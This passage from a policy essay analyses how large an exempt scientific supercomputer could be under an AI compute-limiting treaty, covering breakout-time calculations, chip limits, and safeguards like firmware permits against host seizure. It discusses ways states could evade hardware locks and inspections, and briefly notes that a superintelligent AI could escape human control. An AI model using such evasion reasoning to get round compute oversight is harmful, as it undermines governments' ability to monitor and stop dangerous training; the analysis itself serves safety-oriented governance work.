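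The bigger weakness is that the host physically holds the chips. NVIDIA used a similar lock in 2021 to halve the speed at which one of its gaming cards mined cryptocurrency, but within a month it accidentally released software that removed the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on AI chips would take two to five years to develop. But that estimate assumes a state that fears being caught tampering, and a state that has decided to break the caps openly no longer has that fear. A manufacturer could permanently disable the circuits at the factory, which would be much harder to reverse than a software lock.

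Even a perfect lock can't make a very large computer safe. A machine with a 64-bit peak of 1 exaFLOP/s, and no extra speed for shorter numbers, would finish the forbidden training run in 23 days at half its peak. For the run to take a year, also at half its peak, the machine's peak would have to be about 63 petaFLOP/s, one-sixteenth as high.

A designer could do better by fitting fewer arithmetic circuits of every kind and spending the money on memory. On HPCG, El Capitan reaches 0.6 percent of its peak speed and Fugaku reaches 3 percent, so most of their arithmetic capacity goes unused. A computer that matched Fugaku's HPCG score at 10 percent of peak, and gained no speed from shorter numbers, would have a peak of 160 petaFLOP/s and would take about five months to complete the forbidden run. No machine in the HPCG top ten comes close to 10 percent, so this design is still a target for engineers.

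### Networks and single-purpose machines

A network that connected only neighboring nodes probably wouldn't favor science over AI training, even though many simulations exchange data mainly between neighbors. To combine their corrections to the model, nodes training an AI can form a ring in which each one adds its numbers to a running total and passes it on. If the nodes split the corrections into pieces that circulate at the same time, 2,000 nodes need about 4,000 rounds of messages. At five microseconds each, the delays add up to 20 milliseconds, short compared with a training step of several seconds. Google trains its models on chips linked to their neighbors in a grid.

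Such a network would hamper some simulations more than AI. ECMWF's physics-based model converts the whole atmosphere into a sum of waves and back at every step, which requires distant nodes to exchange data. The 35-trillion-point turbulence simulation on Frontier uses a similar method.

Anton is a family of highly specialized computers that D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed to simulate the motion of proteins and other molecules. Much of each chip is circuitry that calculates forces between pairs of atoms. In 2014 the laboratory reported that Anton 2, with 512 nodes, could simulate 85 microseconds of motion per day for a system of about 23,600 atoms. That was 180 times as fast as any general-purpose computer of the time. The laboratory gave no comparable figure for AI training, but the force circuits can't perform the matrix arithmetic that training needs, so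 Anton 2 would lose nearly all of its speed.

Anton would be an excellent exempt machine for protein researchers, but a climate center couldn't use it. Even in chemistry, demand for it is becoming less certain, because researchers now use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training such networks on LineShine and on another Chinese exascale computer with GPU-like accelerators. Combustion engineers have made a similar change. In *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a neural network performs part of a simulation that ran on Fugaku and China's Sunway. A ban on short-number arithmetic would slow much of this work.

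### Long arithmetic from short numbers

Chip makers are moving away from hardware that separates science from AI. Dongarra compares three generations of NVIDIA chips, whose top speeds were 67, 40 and 33 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and 989, 2,250 and 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. The H200, which is as fast as an H100, was therefore 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits, while the 2026 Rubin chip is 121 times as fast.

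Software can make up for some of the missing 64-bit hardware. The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, cuts each long number into slices, multiplies the slices with short-number circuits, and adds the results. A calculator that could multiply only two-digit numbers could find 1,234 × 5,678 in the same way:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts as 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts as 284,000
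- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The sum is 7,006,652, exactly the right answer.

A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, counting one that the format implies, so it fits into eight slices of seven bits. Multiplying every pair of slices would take 64 short multiplications, but a program can skip the 28 that affect only the last digits. The B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. With 36 of these for each 64-bit operation, it could do at most 125 trillion 64-bit operations a second, three times what its own 64-bit circuits can do. The actual speed is lower because slicing and adding also take time. The same calculation for the H200 gives at most 55 trillion, less than its built-in speed, so the method offered little benefit there.

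Researchers have since reduced the need for 64-bit circuits further. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) multiplies 64-bit matrices using 8-bit floating-point units and replaces the remaining 64-bit steps with integer arithmetic. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) extends the scheme to guarantee the result's accuracy. It also notes earlier work in which emulating 64-bit arithmetic used less energy than doing the same calculation on 64-bit hardware. By August 2026, *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) had adapted the scheme to 4-bit units.

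This makes a precision rule harder to write. If the fastest way to get 64-bit answers is to use AI circuits, a license that requires removing them also slows some of the science it is meant to protect. An inspector also can't assume that a busy 8-bit unit is training AI. But the Ozaki scheme mainly speeds up the multiplication of full matrices, which matters in parts of chemistry and materials science. It does little for a weather model limited mainly by memory speed. Satoshi Matsuoka, who heads RIKEN's supercomputing center, told The Next Platform that only a few programs that simulate physics directly would use full-matrix arithmetic. A weather center could therefore give up the AI circuits with little loss of speed, but a center that served every field could not.

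### Public machines bought for both

Governments are mostly buying computers that suit both science and AI training. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports that JUPITER was designed for both simulation and AI, and describes using it to train a neural network of the atmosphere. The US government's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, has a computer called Lux at Oak Ridge. OLCF reports that Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips, with a combined peak of 317 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits and 20 exaFLOP/s for AI training at 8 bits. Lux has half of Fugaku's Linpack speed, but its 8-bit speed equals that of about 10,000 H100s.

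Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, will have 100,000 NVIDIA chips, according to the lab's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission*. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, Solstice would have two and a half times the computing power of the suggested worldwide pool for exempt science. The American Institute of Physics reports that applications for the new machines range from climate modeling to AI agents that design experiments. NVIDIA's Ian Buck said the company was bringing Argonne the same building blocks that all the major AI labs use (GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*).

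Japan is changing course too. Fugaku's planned successor will combine Fujitsu processors with NVIDIA GPUs. If a treaty is signed in the 2030s, there may therefore be few large scientific machines that are slow at AI, apart from any that China models on LineShine.

### The price of separate hardware

Separate hardware doesn't have to waste electricity. Dividing HPCG speed by power gives 0.54 petaFLOP/s per megawatt for Fugaku, 0.52 for LineShine and 0.59 for El Capitan. Fugaku is within about a tenth of El Capitan's efficiency on this kind of work, despite being several years older. On Linpack, Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's speed per watt, so scientists who need full-matrix arithmetic would pay more for power.

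Most of the extra cost would come from designing a chip that few people buy. NVIDIA can spread its design costs over millions of AI chips, and 88 percent of the world's top supercomputers with accelerators use its products, according to Dongarra. Japan spent about 130 billion yen, then roughly $1.2 billion, to develop and build Fugaku. Frontier, which uses chips derived from a commercial line, cost about $600 million and is three times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, though slightly slower on HPCG. The Next Platform's *Will HPC Be Eaten By Hyperscalers And Clouds?* recounts that Dongarra and two colleagues have argued that scientific computing must follow AI's hardware path or become unaffordable.

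Sharing a chip design among several centers would lower the cost to each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scientific chip costs $500 million to design and the hardware for each center costs another $400 million. A single center would pay $900 million, but five regional centers splitting the design cost would pay $500 million each, a quarter more than the hardware alone.

A compute cap would also change the market that makes AI chips a bargain for science. If the agreement's council used its power to limit chip production, manufacturers would spread the cost of each new design over fewer sales, and science would have less reason to follow AI hardware. But existing AI chips might still be very cheap if their owners could no longer use them for training.

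The imagined license would give centers a reason to pay the difference, because it limits only 16-bit speed. At the same HPL-MxP speed, a Fugaku-type computer would be nearly eight times as fast on HPCG as an El Capitan-type one. A climate modeler choosing between the two under this license would have a strong scientific reason to pick the Fugaku-type computer, even though it is worse at training AI.

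## How fast an exempt center could train a forbidden model

The size limit in an exemption license largely determines how soon a state could finish a forbidden model on the machine. The estimate needs one formula:

run time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches during training. Chips lose the rest mostly while they wait for data from memory or from each other. For 24,000 H100-equivalents, which is JUPITER's size, at 40 percent utilization:

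24,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29 hours, one of 10^25 takes 12 days, and one of 10^26 takes 122 days.

The formula gives five years for a 10^24 FLOP training run on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which makes training 2.5 times as fast. Under their assumptions, JUPITER would take 12 hours instead of 29. The times below use the formula's slower assumptions, so a state with good engineers might finish in less than half the time.

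| Computer | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| Imagined climate center | 8,000 | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year | 5 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 29 hours | 12 days | 122 days | 20 months |
| Suggested worldwide pool for exempt science, if joined | 40,000 | 18 hours | 7 days | 73 days | 1 year |
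| New Carlisle, a commercial AI data center | 700,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 3 weeks |

The last column is the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI also estimated New Carlisle's capacity. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the biggest models of 2026 even higher, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take JUPITER more than four years. But Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take JUPITER only about 41 days. That estimate is rough, and the true time could be anywhere from two weeks to four months.

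So no plausible exempt center could quickly repeat the largest training runs of 2026 from scratch. Such a center would be dangerous only if a much smaller run were enough to produce a forbidden model, because training methods had improved or because the state started from an existing model.

### Whether other countries could stop it in time

Before the run begins, a state needs training software that runs well on that particular machine, a large collection of text, and people who know how to train big models.

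An exempt center could easily obtain the training text. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the text would fill roughly 13 terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s connection can deliver in three hours. Skilled people are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI research. JUPITER's users already include people who train AI models, but a center that only did climate research would have to bring some in, and resident inspectors might notice.

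Experiments could take longer than either. Most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A state that had to invent its own methods might therefore need more than twice the computing of the final run. A state that copied a published method could skip most of the experiments and run small tests on ordinary clusters without telling anyone.

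Preparation time and run time together make up the breakout time. The warning margin is what remains after other countries have noticed and acted:

warning margin = preparation time + run time − time to detect − time to respond

If the result is positive, they stop the machine before the model is finished.

Suppose the host of the imagined climate center decides to train a forbidden model. In this invented timeline, its engineers need 10 days to prepare, inspectors realize what is happening 12 days after the decision, and governments take another 14 days to agree on a response and stop the machine. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP, the run lasts 37 days, so governments stop it 10 + 37 − 12 − 14 = 21 days before it would finish.

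If 10^24 FLOP is enough, the run lasts less than four days. The model is finished about two days after the inspectors notice, and 12 days before anyone stops the machine. With the same preparation, detection and response times, the margins for the two sizes of center are:

| Center | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days too late | 21 days to spare | 350 days to spare |
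| 24,000 H100-equivalents | 15 days too late | 4 days too late | 106 days to spare |

Better inspection alone wouldn't stop the short runs in time. If inspectors had spotted the preparations at the climate center on day 3, the governments, which take 14 days to respond, would have shut down the machine on day 17, three days too late to stop a 10^24 run. Only measures that work within hours or a few days, such as cutting the power, would be fast enough.

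The real deadline is also earlier than the end of the run, because training programs save copies of the model as they go, and a nearly finished copy may be almost as useful as the final one. A 50-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 100 gigabytes, which the same connection could send abroad in 80 seconds. The state could then finish training it on another computer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar quantity, the "response window", for a pause between two rival countries. Each country has to be able to act before the other's secret advance becomes decisive. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 5.7 months two years into the pause, because both sides have kept adding computers. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when the window falls below 6.9 months,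 which happens in month 19. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worthwhile from the start.

Gan assumed the national payoffs behind these figures, so 6.9 months isn't a standard for a real treaty. But the model suggests that exempt centers could weaken an agreement by giving a country that cheats a faster machine and by adding sites to monitor.

### From a deadline to a size limit

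A licensor can turn the formula around, choose a minimum run time and solve for the number of chips:

maximum chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed of each chip × utilization × minimum run time in seconds)

In six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, one H100-equivalent at 40 percent utilization performs 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If training a dangerous model requires 10^24 FLOP and must last at least six months, the center may hold at most about 160 H100-equivalents. The limit rises to about 16,000 if training a dangerous model requires 10^26 FLOP.

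| Smallest dangerous run | At least 6 months | At least 1 year | At least 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 80 | 27 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 800 | 270 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 80,000 | 27,000 |

Under the faster assumptions of Scher and colleagues, every limit falls by a factor of 2.5, so the six-month limits become 64 for 10^24 FLOP and 6,400 for 10^26 FLOP. A cautious licensor should use these lower limits, since a state in a hurry would use the fastest number format that works.

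The choice of deadline matters too. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes defining a whole AI pause this way, modeled on the nuclear deal meant to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It recommends aiming for two to three years, because AI progress is so hard to predict that an estimated three years might turn out to be one, which it considers about the least that slow-moving governments need. Its target covers all the work a skilled, well-funded team would have to do, not just the final run, so it would allow somewhat more chips than the three-year column.

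But the deadline changes the limit by a factor of six, while the size of the smallest dangerous run changes it by a factor of 1,000. Nobody knows that size, as MIRI acknowledges in explaining its thresholds. Researchers can forecast fairly well how more computing will improve a model's ability to predict text, but not when it will enable the model to automate AI research. As a precaution, MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP, which is less computing than was used to train models it did not consider dangerous.

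Some evidence supports a higher figure. The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If a run of that size were enough to cause a catastrophe with the methods of 2025, one would probably have happened by now. But this is weak evidence about what the same amount of computing could do with later methods.

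For scientists, the difference determines whether an exemption is worth having. A center with 160 H100-equivalents would be around a hundred times slower than JUPITER and have to run its climate model on a grid of about five kilometers instead of one. A center with 16,000 would be two-thirds of JUPITER's size. The imagined climate center's 8,000 would be acceptable under a one-year rule, but only if no model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is dangerous.

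### How much capacity an exempt center adds

These limits assume the exempt center is the only large computer available. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the treaty does with everyone else's chips, which is the main point of dispute about how dangerous an exemption would be.

If other large clusters stay intact under monitoring, as Scher and colleagues propose, an exempt center adds very little. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are about 0.1 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, an Epoch AI count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The share is probably smaller now, because Epoch AI's ownership data run only to the end of 2025 and its *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year.

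At the end of 2025, each of the five leading AI developers was using between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or 26 to 73 times JUPITER's capacity. (These figures are based on the chips' 8-bit speed, so a 16-bit count may differ somewhat.) Others probably used most AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. A government that planned to break the treaty openly would take over a commercial data center, where a run that takes 29 hours on JUPITER would take one hour.

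The answer reverses if the treaty breaks up the other clusters, because exemptions become more dangerous as the rules for everyone else get stricter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence might make breakout too fast. They estimate that if countries decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. If one science center with 24,000 chips survived, its host could train a 10^24 FLOP model in 29 hours, while every other country might be a decade or more from doing so.

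Many treaties would fall between these extremes. The inspectorate might leave chips in their buildings but slow the links between them, which a state could perhaps undo in days or weeks if it still had the cables and switches. A treaty might instead require owners to store their chips in small lots. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. In four months, a center of JUPITER's size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run, so the host would have its model just as its rivals finished reassembling their computers.

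Worldwide shares also hide large differences between host states. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. One more science center would add little to either country's capacity as long as the commercial data centers are still there, but it could be nearly all the usable capacity of a country with no other large cluster. By this measure, the safest hosts are the countries that already have the most chips, though smaller countries would want a fair share of the centers.

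Hidden computers are another reason not to treat the exempt center as the only threat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may have no traceable owner. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless the owner conceals them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state with a hidden site as large as the exempt center would have little reason to train a secret model at the center, where foreign inspectors are present. The exempt center is more attractive for an open breakout, when speed matters more than secrecy.

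A host could also leave the treaty legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses a four-month notice period, which would be shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements. The notice would give other countries far more warning than a secret breakout would, if the limits and inspections stayed in force until the notice period ended. Otherwise the host could complete the 10^26 FLOP run before its withdrawal took effect.

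### Several centers under one government

A state with three climate centers of 8,000 H100-equivalents each would have as much capacity as JUPITER, though each center might comply with its license. The state could move the chips into one building, but moving thousands of chips takes time and is hard to hide.

It could also leave the chips where they are and train one model across all three sites. The sites would exchange corrections over ordinary long-distance links, which normally wastes a lot of time. If linking the three centers halved their combined speed (an invented figure), they would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 58 hours, compared with 88 hours for one center alone. The gain is small, but Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow links among the trends that make thresholds harder to maintain. Epoch AI also mentions distributing training across more clusters as one way for AI companies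 to keep growing, which gives those companies a reason to improve the method.

Even unconnected centers would help. One could run experiments while another trained the model, or all three could try different versions at once.

Limiting the size of each center is therefore not enough. If the safe limit is 16,000 H100-equivalents, it should apply to all the exempt hardware that one government could seize, including its share of any multinational center on its territory. Two climate centers would use up that allowance. Close allies might also pool their machines, and a treaty would have trouble defining which countries qualify as close allies.

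### Starting from a model that already exists

The formula assumes that training starts from scratch, but a state could start from an already trained model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Companies have published the parameters of many such models, so no treaty could get them all back. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of these models. JUPITER would reach that limit in three hours and the climate center in nine.

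JUPITER could give a published model 10^25 FLOP of extra training in 12 days, a hundred times what the draft allows. The FLOP count isn't enough to tell how dangerous the result would be, because that also depends on the model and the training data.

A state could also train a new model to imitate an old one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the same reduction were possible for a 10^26 FLOP model, JUPITER would finish training it in under four days instead of 122. That is very uncertain, because DistilBERT was tiny by current standards. Because the new model learns by imitation, distillation is also better for catching up with the best existing model than for passing it.

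Existing models also help with the research. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so progress toward a dangerous system will get faster as it nears one. The essay suggests that a pause could allow more chips if it left only weaker models in use. For example, a pause that leaves GPT-6 in use and allows N chips might have the same breakout time as one that leaves only a weaker model and allows 2N, though the factor of two is only an illustration. The essay would support destroying GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models.

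How large an exempt science center can safely be therefore depends partly on what the treaty does with AI companies' models. If governments removed the most capable models, they might be able to license larger climate computers. Removing them would help less where similar models had already been published.

### A limit that falls every year

As better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the safe size of an exempt center falls in proportion. If the smallest dangerous run shrinks from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the six-month limit drops from 16,000 chips to 1,600.

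The threefold yearly decline in compute that Scher and colleagues use comes from a study of models released up to 2023, and newer estimates are faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of ability. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. Taking older studies into account, its author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. The best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

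| Yearly decline in training FLOP needed | Limit at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3-fold | 16,000 | 5,300 | 1,800 | 590 | 66 |
| 10-fold | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 16 | Less than 1 |
| 20-fold | 16,000 | 800 | 40 | 2 | Less than 1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the imagined climate center would reach its limit one year into its five-year license. At tenfold a year, the time JUPITER would need to train a model as capable as Grok 4 would fall from 20 months to six days after two years.

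There are good reasons to expect slower progress under a treaty. Much of the measured improvement may come from better data, including text written by stronger models, which would stop improving if a treaty blocked those models. Some methods also help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 compared with an older design in small runs, and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. If developers can't train larger models, they may gain less from methods like this. The experiments were very small, though, so they provide only limited evidence.

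MIRI's figures also measure how quickly others catch up with abilities that some model already has. A state trying to surpass every existing model couldn't do it just by copying, so its costs might fall more slowly.

If the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues held the decline in the chip limit to 1.2-fold a year (an invented rate), the limit would fall from 16,000 chips to about 6,400 over five years. A licensor could then allow 6,400 chips from the start and keep that number unchanged until the center's license expired. If the limit fell threefold a year, the same approach would allow 66 chips, too few to be useful for a climate model.

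The other approach is to recalculate the limit every year and make the center shrink to meet it. Few governments would pay for 8,000 chips knowing they might have to switch off half of them after two years. Computers that are slow at AI could run for longer before having to shrink. Fugaku, at about 2,170 H100-equivalents, would stay under the six-month limit for nearly two years at a threefold decline, while JUPITER would exceed it on the first day.

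This matters much less if the commercial data centers are still running under monitoring. Better training methods make their chips more dangerous at the same rate as the exempt center's, so the exempt center's share of the threat stays at about 0.1 percent or less. A treaty that leaves those data centers running could reasonably allow a science center well above the calculated limit. If a treaty dismantled the other clusters, it would have to hold the science center to the limit and keep lowering that limit for as long as training methods improved.

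## Keeping a host state from taking over an exempt center

Inspectors who work at an exempt center every day would notice a takeover at once, but they couldn't prevent it. The host state could use its police or soldiers to escort every foreigner out of the building and keep the computer.

An expert group examined the same danger for nuclear plants in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the group's scenario, a country that hosts a jointly owned plant creates a political emergency, expels the foreign staff, withdraws from the treaty that requires inspections, and runs the plant alone. The group thought joint ownership made this less likely but still possible.

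### What the host would hold on the first day

A host that took over the center would have the chips, network, cooling system and power supply, all in working order. It would also have the programs and research data on the disks, unless users had encrypted them and kept the keys abroad. Some of the center's engineers would be citizens of the host state, or nearly all of them if the center were run the way EuroHPC runs its machines.

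A host state that seized the center would lack the foreign engineers and their passwords, the manufacturer's help, and spare parts. None of this would delay it for long. Engineers with physical access to an ordinary computer can erase it and install new system software, probably within days. Chips fail too slowly to matter. Even if a fifth of them failed each year, which is a pessimistic guess, the imagined climate center would lose only about 160 of its 8,000 chips during a 37-day run. A host that planned the takeover would also have its training software, text and specialists ready.

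Other governments would at least know about a takeover immediately. Suppose they need 14 days to respond, as in the earlier invented timeline, and the host has finished its preparations in secret. The climate center would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP ten days before they acted, while a run of 10^25 FLOP would still need another 23 days. If the smaller run is dangerous, the safeguards have to delay it by at least ten days after the takeover, or by up to two weeks on a machine of JUPITER's size.

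By then, stopping the host would take more than switching the center off. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on sanctions and visa bans, and allows members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. If the host ignored sanctions, disruption could mean sabotage or an airstrike, and governments might well need more than 14 days to agree on either.

### Choosing the host

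One possible safeguard is to put the center in a small or neutral country, which would have fewer AI engineers and more to lose from sanctions. The uranium company Urenco offers a nuclear precedent. When Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up in the early 1970s, an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use.) According to the IAEA group, the partners therefore built the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, as a joint Dutch-German plant with an international team.

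Small countries aren't necessarily short of AI engineers, though. Switzerland has a public supercomputer, Alps, with more than 10,000 GH200 chips, and in 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on it. Training the model's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the amount at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a run. A small host could also give in to a large neighbor that wanted the machine. And a takeover would increase a country's computing capacity proportionally far more if it had no other big cluster.

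Eurodif, a second European uranium venture, put its only plant in France, which already had nuclear weapons. France kept the technology to itself, while Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for shares of the fuel. France had little to gain from a takeover, and its partners learned nothing that would help them build bombs. An exempt center could copy this by locating in a country that already has many AI chips and giving foreign scientists computing hours. The partners wouldn't be able to see much of what the host was doing, which is a serious drawback if the purpose is to prevent breakout.

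Eurodif also shows that a host can end up with most of a joint plant without seizing it. Italy took 23 percent of the production and then couldn't use it all because its nuclear power program had slowed. Iran had the same problem and got most of its initial investment back. The French share grew in both cases. Partners in a computing center might also drop out when budgets tighten, so its charter should limit how much of their share the host may buy.

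### Spreading the machines among countries

In 1946, a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a more radical answer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that an international Atomic Development Authority, with a staff from many countries, own and run all dangerous nuclear operations, including uranium mining and the production of bomb material. Nations and companies could do safer work under license. The committee had started by trying to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection couldn't be the main safeguard as long as nations ran the dangerous work themselves.

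*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumed that a host could overpower any guards the Authority posted at a plant, since a United Nations force could be "little more than a token". The Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would alarm everyone, and the country would still need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The report also called for plants designed to minimize danger, with small stocks of bomb material. The Soviet Union rejected a later version, the Baruch Plan, so the idea has never been tested.

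Spreading the capacity would help with computers too. A host that seized one of five regional centers with 8,000 chips each would need 37 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, compared with a week if all 40,000 chips were in one place. Buying hardware that is slow at AI training would also make a seizure less dangerous, as a safer design does for a nuclear plant.

But the committee's main protection, geographical balance, doesn't carry over to AI. If one country built nuclear bombs, the others could restore the balance by building their own and deterring it from using them. If a host trained a forbidden AI model, the others could match it only by training forbidden models in their own exempt centers. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligent AI could escape human control whoever builds it. If so, a balanced race would be worse than a lone violator. Geographical balance helps against a state that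 wants an advantage over its rivals, but it doesn't reduce the risk of accidentally losing control of an AI.

The 1946 plan would also have left the plants in the United States while the Authority was being set up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says this would put the United States in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down. A network of exempt centers would probably start with the same imbalance, using existing machines in the few countries that have them.

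### Mixed staff and the Urenco record

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Foreign engineers who help run the machine would be a further safeguard, because a host that took over the center would have to replace them. The IAEA group judged that multinational staff and closely connected work made a joint plant safer than a national one. Partners watch each other, and if the host expels them, other countries have warning and a reason to retaliate.

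Urenco is the best long-running example. It has enriched uranium for more than fifty years under a treaty between its three governments, and no member has taken over a plant. A joint committee of the governments controls security, technology exports and the choice of sites, while managers run the business. In a 1993 reorganization, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) in the Netherlands, and centrifuge research in Germany.

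A member may leave with a year's notice. The IAEA group found that a departing member could keep the plant on its territory running but would have trouble making centrifuges for new capacity and restarting research. That prospect is a good deterrent for a country that wants a uranium industry for decades. A similar prospect would deter the host of an exempt center much less, because a host that wants to train one forbidden model needs the existing chips for days or weeks and may never need new ones.

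We also shouldn't read too much into Urenco's record, because its members are close allies, Britain already had nuclear weapons, and neither Germany nor the Netherlands has shown much interest in seizing a plant.

Urenco's big failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco project, where he saw the secret designs and translated some of the documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and the country used the stolen designs to enrich uranium for bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sharing a plant had made it harder for a host to misuse but had given more people access to its secrets. The IAEA group lists this tradeoff among the drawbacks of joint plants.

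An exempt center has fewer secrets of this kind, since its chips are commercial products and many climate models are public. The main concern is people with access to its safeguards, such as a foreign engineer who could sell the host a password or describe how the inspectors' sensors work.

Foreign staff would delay a takeover by a prepared host by perhaps a few days. The delay could be somewhat longer if no single country's citizens knew how to run the whole machine, but engineers at any AI company have worked with similar chips and networks, and a host could hire some of them in advance.

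### Parts, permits and off switches

The inspectorate could own an essential part of the computer's network, the top layer of switches that connects groups of nodes to each other. Foreign staff could keep these switches in locked cages and disable them if soldiers arrived. If this split the climate center's computer into 16 separate groups of 500 chips, one group alone would need about two months for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

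The host would try to replace the switches. If it had commercial data centers, it could borrow switches from them, perhaps within days. A host without any would have to import them, which could take weeks if other countries blocked the sale. Foreign custody therefore works best in the small countries where a takeover would otherwise bring the largest gain. Locked cages exist today, but a switch that a guard could permanently ruin within a minute or two would probably need a special design. The guard would also have to act before the police got through the door.

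Permits that expire would not depend on anyone's courage. In one version, firmware-based offline licensing, the chip's built-in software enforces the permit:

1. The inspectorate writes a permit for a certain amount of computing on a certain chip, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. The chip checks the signature and starts a counter.
3. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new permit.

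A host that expelled the inspectors could keep using the machine only until the last permits expired. With 30-day permits, it could complete eight training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. With daily permits, it could use about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little to train a forbidden model from scratch but more than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for further training of an existing model.

Daily permits would also make weather forecasts depend on the inspectorate's office. A broken cable or a political quarrel could stop the forecasts, so chips without a permit should ideally still work in small groups that can run a coarse forecast. Each permit should cover a set number of operations instead of hours, because a host could set a clock back.

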